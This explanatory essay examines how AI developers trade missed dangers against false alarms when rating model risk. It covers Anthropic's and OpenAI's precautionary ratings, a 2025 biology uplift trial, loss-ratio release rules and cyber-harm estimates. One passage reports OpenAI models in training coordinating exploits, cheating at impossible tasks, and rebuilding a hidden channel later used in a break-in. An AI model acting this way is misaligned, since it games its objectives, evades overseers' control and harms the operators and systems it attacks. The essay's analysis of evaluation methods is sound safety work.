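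Supporters reply that the test has served its purpose, because a model that passes it gets safeguards until someone has better evidence, and evaluators move on to ruling out the next threshold. That works only if they have good tests for the next threshold, and Anthropic's were already becoming less able to rule it out. On a set of creative-biology questions for ASL-4, Sonnet 3.7 had scored about 41%, while SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to get roughly 10%. Anthropic could only check that Opus 4 was not much better than Sonnet 3.7. It treated this as weak evidence, because models can cross a threshold through a series of improvements that each look small in such a comparison.

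In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new policy that puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This makes better use of mixed evidence, but under the older rule the company had the advantage of knowing what to do when it lacked enough evidence to decide.

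### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI faced the problem of small steps in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out long tasks for its user. OpenAI found that it performed close to an earlier model, o3, on most biology tests but did better on work that required many sources. It correctly answered four of ten questions that called for a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but that its errors could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

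None of this was definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for a High rating in biology, but OpenAI rated it High anyway. Its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several minor gains could together be enough for a model to reach it. This is one of the better arguments for precaution, because a developer that waits for a single decisive jump in capability may never see one.

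Much of the burden fell on biologists. OpenAI trained the system never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use topics, which include work on vaccines and medicines, and ran automated checks on all of its traffic. It was still building a programme to give vetted customers a less restricted version. It is less clear how much the High label improved security. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had implemented its own security controls for High models.

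In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but could no longer rule it out. The tests' simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder, and CVE-Bench, the benchmark for consistency, covers only web applications. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High for lack of consistency, yet it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, against 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With three runs at each of 34 challenges, this reference calculates the difference as about three runs in 102. A gap that small could easily be luck, though OpenAI had other evidence and those runs may not have decided the rating.

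Paying ChatGPT users could immediately use GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reported that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model's use at scale, and unrestricted use for high-risk security work.

The largest precaution so far concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security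 controls.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It became the first model OpenAI designated Critical. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples come from browser software and an operating system, so the designation still involves some extrapolation. Still, the doubt was resolved in only 25 days, and the more dangerous possibility turned out to be right. A company that had waited for proof would have spent those days developing Astra under weaker controls.

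OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the burden. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing used by the activity it covered. Part of this was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so the precaution does not account for all of it. Before the release, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and it limited advanced security uses to a small group of testers at first.

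That last restriction weakens the claim that false alarms are easy to undo. Security teams need the same skills as attackers because they have to find flaws to fix them. CSIS notes that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the break-in within hours rather than days, and argues that defenders should get capable tools before attackers do. If a restriction leaves a hospital's network unpatched and someone attacks it, lifting the restriction a month later doesn't help the hospital. OpenAI gives defenders access in stages, which seems right in principle, but its value depends on how quickly they get that access.

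### Whether false alarms get corrected

The case for precaution depends on developers correcting false alarms, and so far there is little sign that they do. Anthropic said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further study showed that Opus 4 did not need them. OpenAI carried its High rating in biology over to GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence, and by the time of GPT-5.3-Codex it was routinely applying the rating to the whole series.

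Lifting such a rating takes strong evidence, which is slow to gather. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models provides the right kind of evidence. It found no significant effect, which weakly suggests that that year's biology ratings may have been premature. But by the time the results of such a trial are published, developers are selling newer models that it did not test. In practice, a false alarm may therefore lead to a standing restriction on a whole line of models rather than a month's delay. Supporters can answer that a developer can refine its filters and exempt vetted users before the rating is lifted, as Anthropic did.

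Repeated alarms without visible harm may also reduce trust, especially when the wording is imprecise. OpenAI wrote in its documents that it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'", as Fortune reported. If no wave of attacks follows, people may remember his version and conclude that OpenAI was wrong. That conclusion would be unwarranted, since the safeguards may have prevented the attacks. Developers can limit this loss of trust by stating which ratings are findings and which are precautions.

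Playing down warnings has also gone badly. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat at impossible tasks. OpenAI discovered this activity after it caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their channel, which they later used during the break-in. OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved Critical, and it is arguable whether the break-in meets that definition. If it does, OpenAI had already missed a Critical model before it raised the alarm about Astra.

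## The case for avoiding false alarms first

Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to models without establishing that the models needed them. People who put avoiding false alarms first think that a developer should have better evidence before it restricts a model, at least if the restriction is burdensome. A restriction denies researchers help they could have used, and one adopted under uncertainty can stay in place after the uncertainty is resolved. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also make an argument from legitimacy, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument applies more clearly to a law than to a company's limits on its own product.

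### Why passing a test proves so little

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Righetti (2024) explains why better evidence is scarce. He imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon.

The model does well on biology exams, but it may only be repeating what anyone could look up. The company therefore asks experts for questions that a web search can't answer. The UK's AI Safety Institute ran a test like this, and the best models of the day did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and free use of the internet. This still tests only knowledge, and a harder test is whether the model can work out why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. Future House, a start-up, found that models did far worse at this than PhD-level researchers,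 though the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't.

At this point the company can release its model with some confidence. If next year's model passes the same test, an amateur might still not know what to ask it, or might lack the manual skill to follow its advice, so the company then needs a laboratory trial with real people. If the model helps there too, sceptics can object that the virus was an easy one to make, that terrorists don't have professional laboratories, or that planning the attack and getting the materials would have stopped them.

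A model's failure on any of these tests is reassuring, but a pass only leads to a demand for the next test. No test in the series proves danger, which is a problem for anyone who wants that proof first.

Righetti also worries about misses. In August 2024, he warned that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. He was nearly right about the tests. In a post for METR (2026), he reported that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence, but their safeguards were fairly cheap. Pausing development, one of the measures Righetti had in mind, would cost much more and need a stronger case.

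### A test that would persuade a sceptic

Righetti proposes working backwards from a result that would justify such measures. In his ideal test, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each gets $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. They must find a procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the manual skills by themselves. Anyone who succeeds wins a large prize.

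He accepts that safety would require changes. Participants could work on a virus known to be defective, and a trusted team working with the police could carry out the most dangerous steps. He also expects people to disagree about whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or whether it would take 50%. OpenAI faced this problem in an earlier study of written biology tasks, where it treated an expert's score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern and admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary.

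Righetti wants people to agree on such tests before they need them. This probably matters more than how realistic the tests are, because a sceptic who has not committed to a figure beforehand can always find another difference between the laboratory and a real attack.

### How an uplift trial works

Righetti's ideal test is an uplift trial, which compares people who have an AI system's help with people who do not. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions, or arms: people with ordinary tools such as web search, people with the same tools plus the model, and the model alone. The uplift ratio, which Anthropic reported for its planning trial, is the second group's performance divided by the first's.

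The model-alone arm helps explain a result, because people may not get a model to do everything it can. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI help scored 28% on SecureBio's virology questions, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61%. Some of the gap may be due to these models being newer than those the novices used, but a trial that tested only people could easily understate what a model can contribute. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) includes a model-alone group and a group of experts partly for this reason.

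A valid trial assigns people to the arms at random, so that ability and experience differ between them only by chance. Every arm gets the same time and equipment. The people judging the results do not know which arm each result came from, and the researchers register the main outcome and the analysis before they see the data. The tasks must also predict the harmful ability they stand in for, which is harder to arrange. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that performance on a safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks.

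Finally, the trial needs enough people. Its power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size, so a trial with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. Earlier trials were mostly small. Anthropic had eight people per arm in a study of acquiring a virus, and OpenAI had 25 in a study of research tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that its pilot with OpenAI's o1 model was too small to give statistically significant results.

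### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Righetti was one of the paper's authors. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it but had no authority over its design.

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand.

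Participants faced five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus formed the core sequence. The other two tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a quantity of RNA. Participants got an objective for each task but no procedure, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them so that the assessors could not tell which arm each sample came from.

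The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it and five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
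| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time, so the trial gives no sign of uplift on its main outcome. Other results hint at a benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

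The result surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and people with good forecasting records to predict it. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Tests on computers would also have led them to overestimate how much AI helps. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on biology tasks done on a computer. The laboratory trial does not support alarm on that scale, and this is probably the best evidence for making it the priority to avoid false alarms.

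### What the trial leaves open

Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. A calculation for this reference, using the trial's own test, found that the AI group would have needed 13 successes against the internet group's five for the difference to be statistically significant. That is about 2.6 times the success rate, so even a doubling in the observed rate would not have been significant.

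Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would therefore miss such an effect nearly two times in three. It would miss a tripling of the odds (a success rate of about 17%) roughly one time in four.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The help may therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, although they estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after the fact because low success rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust than the main result.

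Whether this excludes a meaningful effect depends on the threshold. The interval rules out a fivefold uplift, the level Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example, but not a twofold one. A regulator with a twofold limit would not restrict these models if it acted only after a trial had shown harm, but would restrict them on the same data if it required developers to show that uplift is below the limit. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the second approach. They think a miss is the worse error and want any claim of "no effect" to rest on evidence that the effect lies within bounds set in advance.

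Even a clear result may not settle the argument as Righetti hoped. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. Their answers also moved closer together, which partly supports Righetti, but a doubling of a small risk might not persuade a sceptic to accept a pause.

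The setting also limits what the trial can show about attackers. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or join the tasks into one project, which made their work easier than in Righetti's ideal test. But they had only eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture to analyse. An attacker might have more time and be better at using the models.

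The result also does not show that a lack of hands-on skill held people back. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on personal instruction. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

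Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but many had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used or had chosen a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. Their 41% success rate is much higher than the whole group's 16%, though people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

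### The price of waiting for proof

The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of good benchmarks. Righetti estimates that two well-known sets of biology questions cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Time and staff were scarcer than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

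A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the odds would be slower still. With the formula and 90% power that Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, it would need about 440 people in each arm, nearly six times as many as they had (calculated for this reference). An easier task, at which more people succeed, would need fewer people, but sceptics could again object that it was too easy.

The result also cannot be attributed to any single model. Participants could switch whenever they liked among three companies' models, including Claude Opus 4, and some had GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 for the last weeks. Anthropic therefore could not use the result by itself to show that Opus 4 was safe without its extra safeguards.

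If developers leave models unrestricted until a trial like this shows harm, they will therefore miss many moderate effects and learn of the large ones late. Supporters reply that much of the delay is avoidable. Researchers can design the tasks, obtain ethical approval and train staff before a worrying model exists, and they already have a baseline for novices from the 2025 trial. They can then reserve human trials for models that cheaper tests flag. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to forecast uplift and running a human trial when the forecast passes a set level. Righetti proposes trials about twice a year, and perhaps continuous recruitment when decision-makers need constant evidence.

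This would help, but eight weeks in the laboratory is still longer than the days or few weeks companies usually have between finishing a model and planning its release. The cheaper tests also have to leave some models unflagged, but new models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so a comparison with experts would flag nearly every frontier model for a laboratory trial. A prepared trial for novices is also of little use if the worry is that a model could help a team of experts design a new weapon. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for something nobody has done before.

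Someone also has to decide what happens to the model during the trial. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards. He also wants companies to build and test those safeguards beforehand, as Anthropic did. His view of less burdensome safeguards is therefore close to that of people who put avoiding misses first, and he asks for strong proof mainly before very burdensome measures. His arrangement does not work for models with published files, because developers cannot recall them.

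## The case for pricing both errors

Righetti asks for strong proof mainly before burdensome measures, and so already weighs the harm each error would do. The third view is that developers and regulators should do this openly for every decision. They would assign a number to the harm from a miss, the harm from a false alarm and the burden of the testing itself, then choose the protocol with the lowest expected loss, the statistical term for the average total.

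On this view, if the worst a model could do is help with petty fraud, its developer should tolerate a fair number of misses to avoid false alarms. If the model might help someone start an epidemic, the developer should tolerate many false alarms to avoid a miss.

### When to release

Kaur derives the release rule from the two ways of losing. Releasing a model causes a loss if the model is dangerous, and restricting it causes a loss if the model is acceptable. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the test results. Releasing has the lower expected loss when

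*q* × (cost of a miss) ≤ (1 − *q*) × (cost of a false alarm).

Dividing both sides by (1 − *q*) and by the loss from a miss gives *q*/(1 − *q*) ≤ 1/*L*. The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the model is dangerous given the test result. *L* is the loss ratio, the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should release the model only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. If a miss is fifty times as bad, the limit is about 2%.

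The rule also determines how strong the evidence must be. Posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. A result therefore justifies release if its likelihood ratio is at most 1/(*L* × prior odds). Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a false alarm and thinks beforehand that the model is as likely to be dangerous as not. To justify release, this regulator needs a result at least a hundred times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

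A fixed limit on risk, such as the 0.1% that METR used as an example, stays the same however bad a false alarm would be.

### The cut-off in the worked example

In the invented example from the beginning, an acceptable model succeeds in 5% of runs and a dangerous one in 20%. Suppose evaluators make 30 runs and start with a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous (odds of 1 to 9). Ignoring the cost of the runs, the expected loss is 0.1 × *L* × (miss rate) + 0.9 × (false-alarm rate), where *L* is the loss from a miss and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. The table gives the results, which were calculated for this report, as were the other figures for this example.

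| Alarm at | Dangerous model missed | Acceptable model flagged | Expected loss, *L* = 5 | Expected loss, *L* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 1% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 3 successes | 4% | 19% | 0.19 | **0.39** |
| 4 successes | 12% | 6% | **0.12** | 0.67 |
| 5 successes | 26% | 2% | 0.14 | 1.29 |

The best cut-off is four successes if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm (*L* = 5), and three if it is fifty times as bad (*L* = 50). The likelihood ratio gives the same cut-offs. For 30 runs, it is 0.13 with two successes, 0.62 with three and 2.9 with four, rising by a factor of 4.75 with each additional success. The model can be released only if the ratio is at most 9/*L*. When *L* is 5, that limit is 1.8, which allows at most three successes. When *L* is 50, it is 0.18, which allows at most two.

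Evaluators don't need to know *L* precisely to use the rule. Four successes is the best cut-off for any *L* between about 3 and 15, and three is best for any *L* between about 15 and 69. But if *L* is above roughly 1,560, even 30 failures in a row would not justify release, so there would be no point in running this test.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the developer does after the alarm, so one test can have several cut-offs. Suppose a miss costs 50 units, adding filters to an acceptable model costs 1, and pausing work on it costs 10. Suppose also that filters would prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model. The developer should then add filters from three successes and pause from five. At four successes, a pause could still prevent the remaining 20% of the harm, but the chance that the model is dangerous, about 25%, is too low to justify the extra cost. This largely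 reconciles the first two views. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 and Righetti's demand for strong proof before a pause can both be right, because the false alarms they risk have such different costs.

### When more runs are worth buying

A developer can use the same calculation to decide whether a longer test is worth the money. With ten runs, a 10% prior and *L* at 5, the best cut-off is two successes and the expected loss is 0.27 false alarms. Thirty runs reduce the expected loss to 0.12, a saving of about 0.15 of a false alarm. If a false alarm would cost the developer $1 million, the 20 extra runs are worth buying for less than about $149,000 in total, or $7,500 each.

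With *L* at 50, the extra runs are worth more, about 0.51 of a false alarm, or $25,000 a run for the same developer. The ten-run test is almost worthless in this case, because flagging every model without testing has an expected loss of 0.900, and ten runs with the best cut-off reduce it only to 0.898. A developer that can afford only ten runs might as well skip them and add the safeguards.

### Pricing harm from cyberattacks

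These examples take *L* as given, but a real protocol needs estimates of actual harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes using expected harm to set minimum capability thresholds for all developers. At present, developers' thresholds differ so much that the same ability can have different consequences. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

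Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten pathways, such as phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) and ransomware (locking a victim's files until they pay). For each pathway, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They add up the harm that AI contributes across all pathways, then scale the total according to how the developer releases the model.

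For ransomware attacks on large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and a loss of $4 million for each success. They assume that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000. They take Mythos Preview's six successes in ten on the simulated network as the success rate, which gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The ten pathways together come to $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model through its developer's servers. Other forms of release change the total:

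| Who can use the model | Exposure, compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model's files | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

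They compare their figure with $1 billion, the damage at which a single incident counts as catastrophic under California's frontier AI law. To bring the harm below that level, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because their figure is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes.

The test results are measurements, but few of the other inputs are. The starting figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime comes from a review of 27 earlier estimates, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the split between pathways themselves and adjusted it to add up to $500 billion. They also assumed values for the extra attempts and the exposure factors, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. They put the success rate of an attack on a company's network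 at 60%, but multiplying estimates for each phase of the attack gives 8.4%. They report this gap but don't resolve it.

Their calculation also applies AI's higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs used the same model and raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion a year, more than the $12 billion from new attempts (a calculation for this reference). But the estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which matters most for the common crimes that make up 73% of the total. Anterola and colleagues find that if defenders offset three quarters of the harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

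The finding that public access exceeds $1 billion is fairly robust to all of this. To reverse it, the assumptions would together have to overstate the result by a factor of about 68, or about 14 if the cost of cybercrime is at the low end of its range. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, so almost any popular tool that criminals find useful might exceed it.

### The provisional cyber threshold

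Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks on the simulated network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. They do not derive this cyber threshold from the dollar figure. No model before 2026 had completed an attack on the network, and they think the first completions marked a real change in ability.

They calculate, though, that public access to a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing and similar crimes. The proposed threshold would allow public access to this model, although its expected harm is about fifty times the $1 billion reference. They write that the threshold would stand even if they revised the dollar figures. That seems reasonable for a minimum standard on network attacks, but it means the threshold is based on an observed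 jump in ability rather than on expected harm.

Their alarm rule also has a statistical flaw. To prevent a single lucky success from setting off the alarm, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But the lower end of the interval they chose (the Clopper–Pearson interval) is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%, so a single success still sets off the alarm. They could fix this by requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive rate, but they would then have to justify that rate.

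The larger gap is that the calculation prices only misses. It doesn't estimate what customers or defenders lose when a developer restricts a model. Suppose a year of needless restriction costs $2 billion, an invented figure. The harm that depends on breaking into company networks is $18 billion, or between $3.6 billion and $36 billion across the range for global cybercrime. *L* would then be 9, and the best cut-off in the 30-run example would be four successes. At the low end of the harm range, *L* would be 1.8 and the best cut-off five successes. At the high end, *L* would be 18 and the best cut-off three. Even a tenfold uncertainty about harm would therefore move the cut-off by only one success in either direction.

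### Biology and automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to biological weapons but do not arrive at a threshold. They divide an attack into six stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. If every stage is necessary, the probability of a successful attack is the product of each stage's probability of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Where an attacker has several routes through a stage, only one has to work. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of completing the stage, so a calculation that considers only one route understates the danger.

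There are no good numbers to put into this structure. Insurers, police and security companies collect data on cybercrime, so wrong estimates can be corrected, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate of how many people would try one, how often they would succeed or how many would die. Existing tests don't supply the missing numbers either. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that covers every stage of an attack, leaves room for models to improve and has been validated outside one company. They say that once experts have estimated AI's effect on each stage, a threshold might be a doubling of the probability of success, with the improvement concentrated in acquisition, preparation and delivery.

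They restrict it to those stages because models already do very well on tests of planning and theory, and they argue that further gains in these areas won't change the overall probability of a successful attack while the physical stages remain difficult. This is true if a new model helps with planning no more than its predecessors did. But if an attacker has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan without AI and a 90% chance with it, AI makes the whole attack nine times as likely to succeed, however hard the physical stages are. The attack may still be unlikely to succeed, but expected harm also depends on the number of deaths, which could be enormous.

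For automated AI research they give up on pricing harm, since nothing comparable has happened before and the harm could arrive in many ways. They look instead for a standard that the three leading companies have implicitly accepted. Anthropic's policy specifies a doubling of the rate of progress, measured over a year, and OpenAI's specifies progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If this means three months, both add a year's worth of progress beyond what the normal rate would produce. They propose an alarm when a company's models improve at no less than five times the earlier trend for at least three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

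By this measure, progress from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was 2.66 times Anthropic's earlier trend, well below the threshold. But the two policies are equivalent only in the total they add. A company could progress steadily at twice the trend for a year and meet Anthropic's condition without ever coming near five times the trend. The proposed threshold is therefore lenient, as one might expect of a minimum that all three companies could accept. It includes no estimate of harm, so a loss ratio cannot be derived from it.

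### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Adding up separate pathways ignores the connections between them. A criminal may steal a password through phishing and use it in a ransomware attack, so a model that makes phishing more effective also increases ransomware attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose representing such connections with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable's possible states depends on the states of the variables that point to it. New evidence about one variable, such as a test result, changes the probabilities of the others.

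In their phishing example, the variables include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to a victim, and how much of the work attackers can automate. These influence the volume of attacks and, eventually, the probability of crossing a threshold. Evaluators could run the network forwards to see what a more capable model would change, or backwards to find which developments would most probably have led to an intolerable outcome. They could also vary one input at a time to find out which matters most. This would help them choose tests, because testing a variable that barely affects the outcome is not worth much.

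Jackson and colleagues object to sharp cut-offs in developers' policies, under which a model counts as safe on one side of a line and risky on the other. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and the loss-ratio rule turns a probability into that decision. The two proposals therefore work well together. The network estimates the probability of danger, and the loss ratio sets how high that probability can be for the model to be released.

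Jackson and colleagues list the network's variables and kinds of evidence but have not yet filled in a working set of probabilities. Doing so would be difficult with the available evidence. In one study they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, about as many as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. That result could inform the variable for tailoring. Recorded phishing attacks rose by 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but that period began more than two years before AI chatbots became popular, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. Jackson and colleagues would fill such gaps with expert estimates and update them regularly, which takes continuing work.

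A network would probably be more useful than a simple sum for comparing safeguards or deciding what to test next. But for a single release decision, it may add precision that the data can't support. Anterola and colleagues' sum is cruder, but a reader can check every multiplication and see which assumption affects the result most.

### Disagreement about the prior

Evaluators have no record of how often new models turn out to be dangerous, so the prior is a judgement. They can base it on how previous models did and how much the new one has improved, but two reasonable people might still say 1% and 10%. In the 30-run example, this changes the best cut-off as follows:

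| Chance of danger before the test | *L* = 5 | *L* = 50 | *L* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 successes | 4 successes | 3 successes |
| 10% | 4 successes | 3 successes | 1 success |
| 50% | 3 successes | 1 success | never release |

The cut-off depends only on the product of the loss ratio and the prior odds. Someone who thinks danger is unlikely but very harmful (1% and *L* = 50) chooses nearly the same cut-off as someone who thinks it is more likely but less harmful (10% and *L* = 5). People can therefore agree on a protocol while disagreeing about how likely or how harmful the danger is. But a developer that wants a lenient cut-off can get one by quietly choosing a low prior, so Kaur asks evaluators to publish both the loss ratio and the prior odds behind any cut-off. They should also fix both before they see the results.

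### Whether catastrophe can have a price

Expected loss is less helpful when rare disasters dominate it. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion adds $1 billion to the expected loss, while a 1-in-100,000 chance adds $100 million. No available evidence can distinguish the two probabilities, yet the choice between them can change *L* by a factor of ten. Simply adding up harms also makes ten thousand thefts of $1 million equal to one disaster costing $10 billion. Many people would consider the disaster worse, especially if a country could not recover from it. Evaluators can account for this by giving large losses extra weight, but they then have to agree on the weight.

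Some people object to trading misses against false alarms when a miss could be catastrophic. In an online exchange about early company safety policies, one participant expected evaluators to be able to make this trade, and another asked whether that applied only when a miss would not be a catastrophe. The first replied that people would have to make the trade even for risks to the whole world. The second worried that evaluators could be falsely confident because they might not think of the test that mattered, even if no model was deliberately deceiving them.

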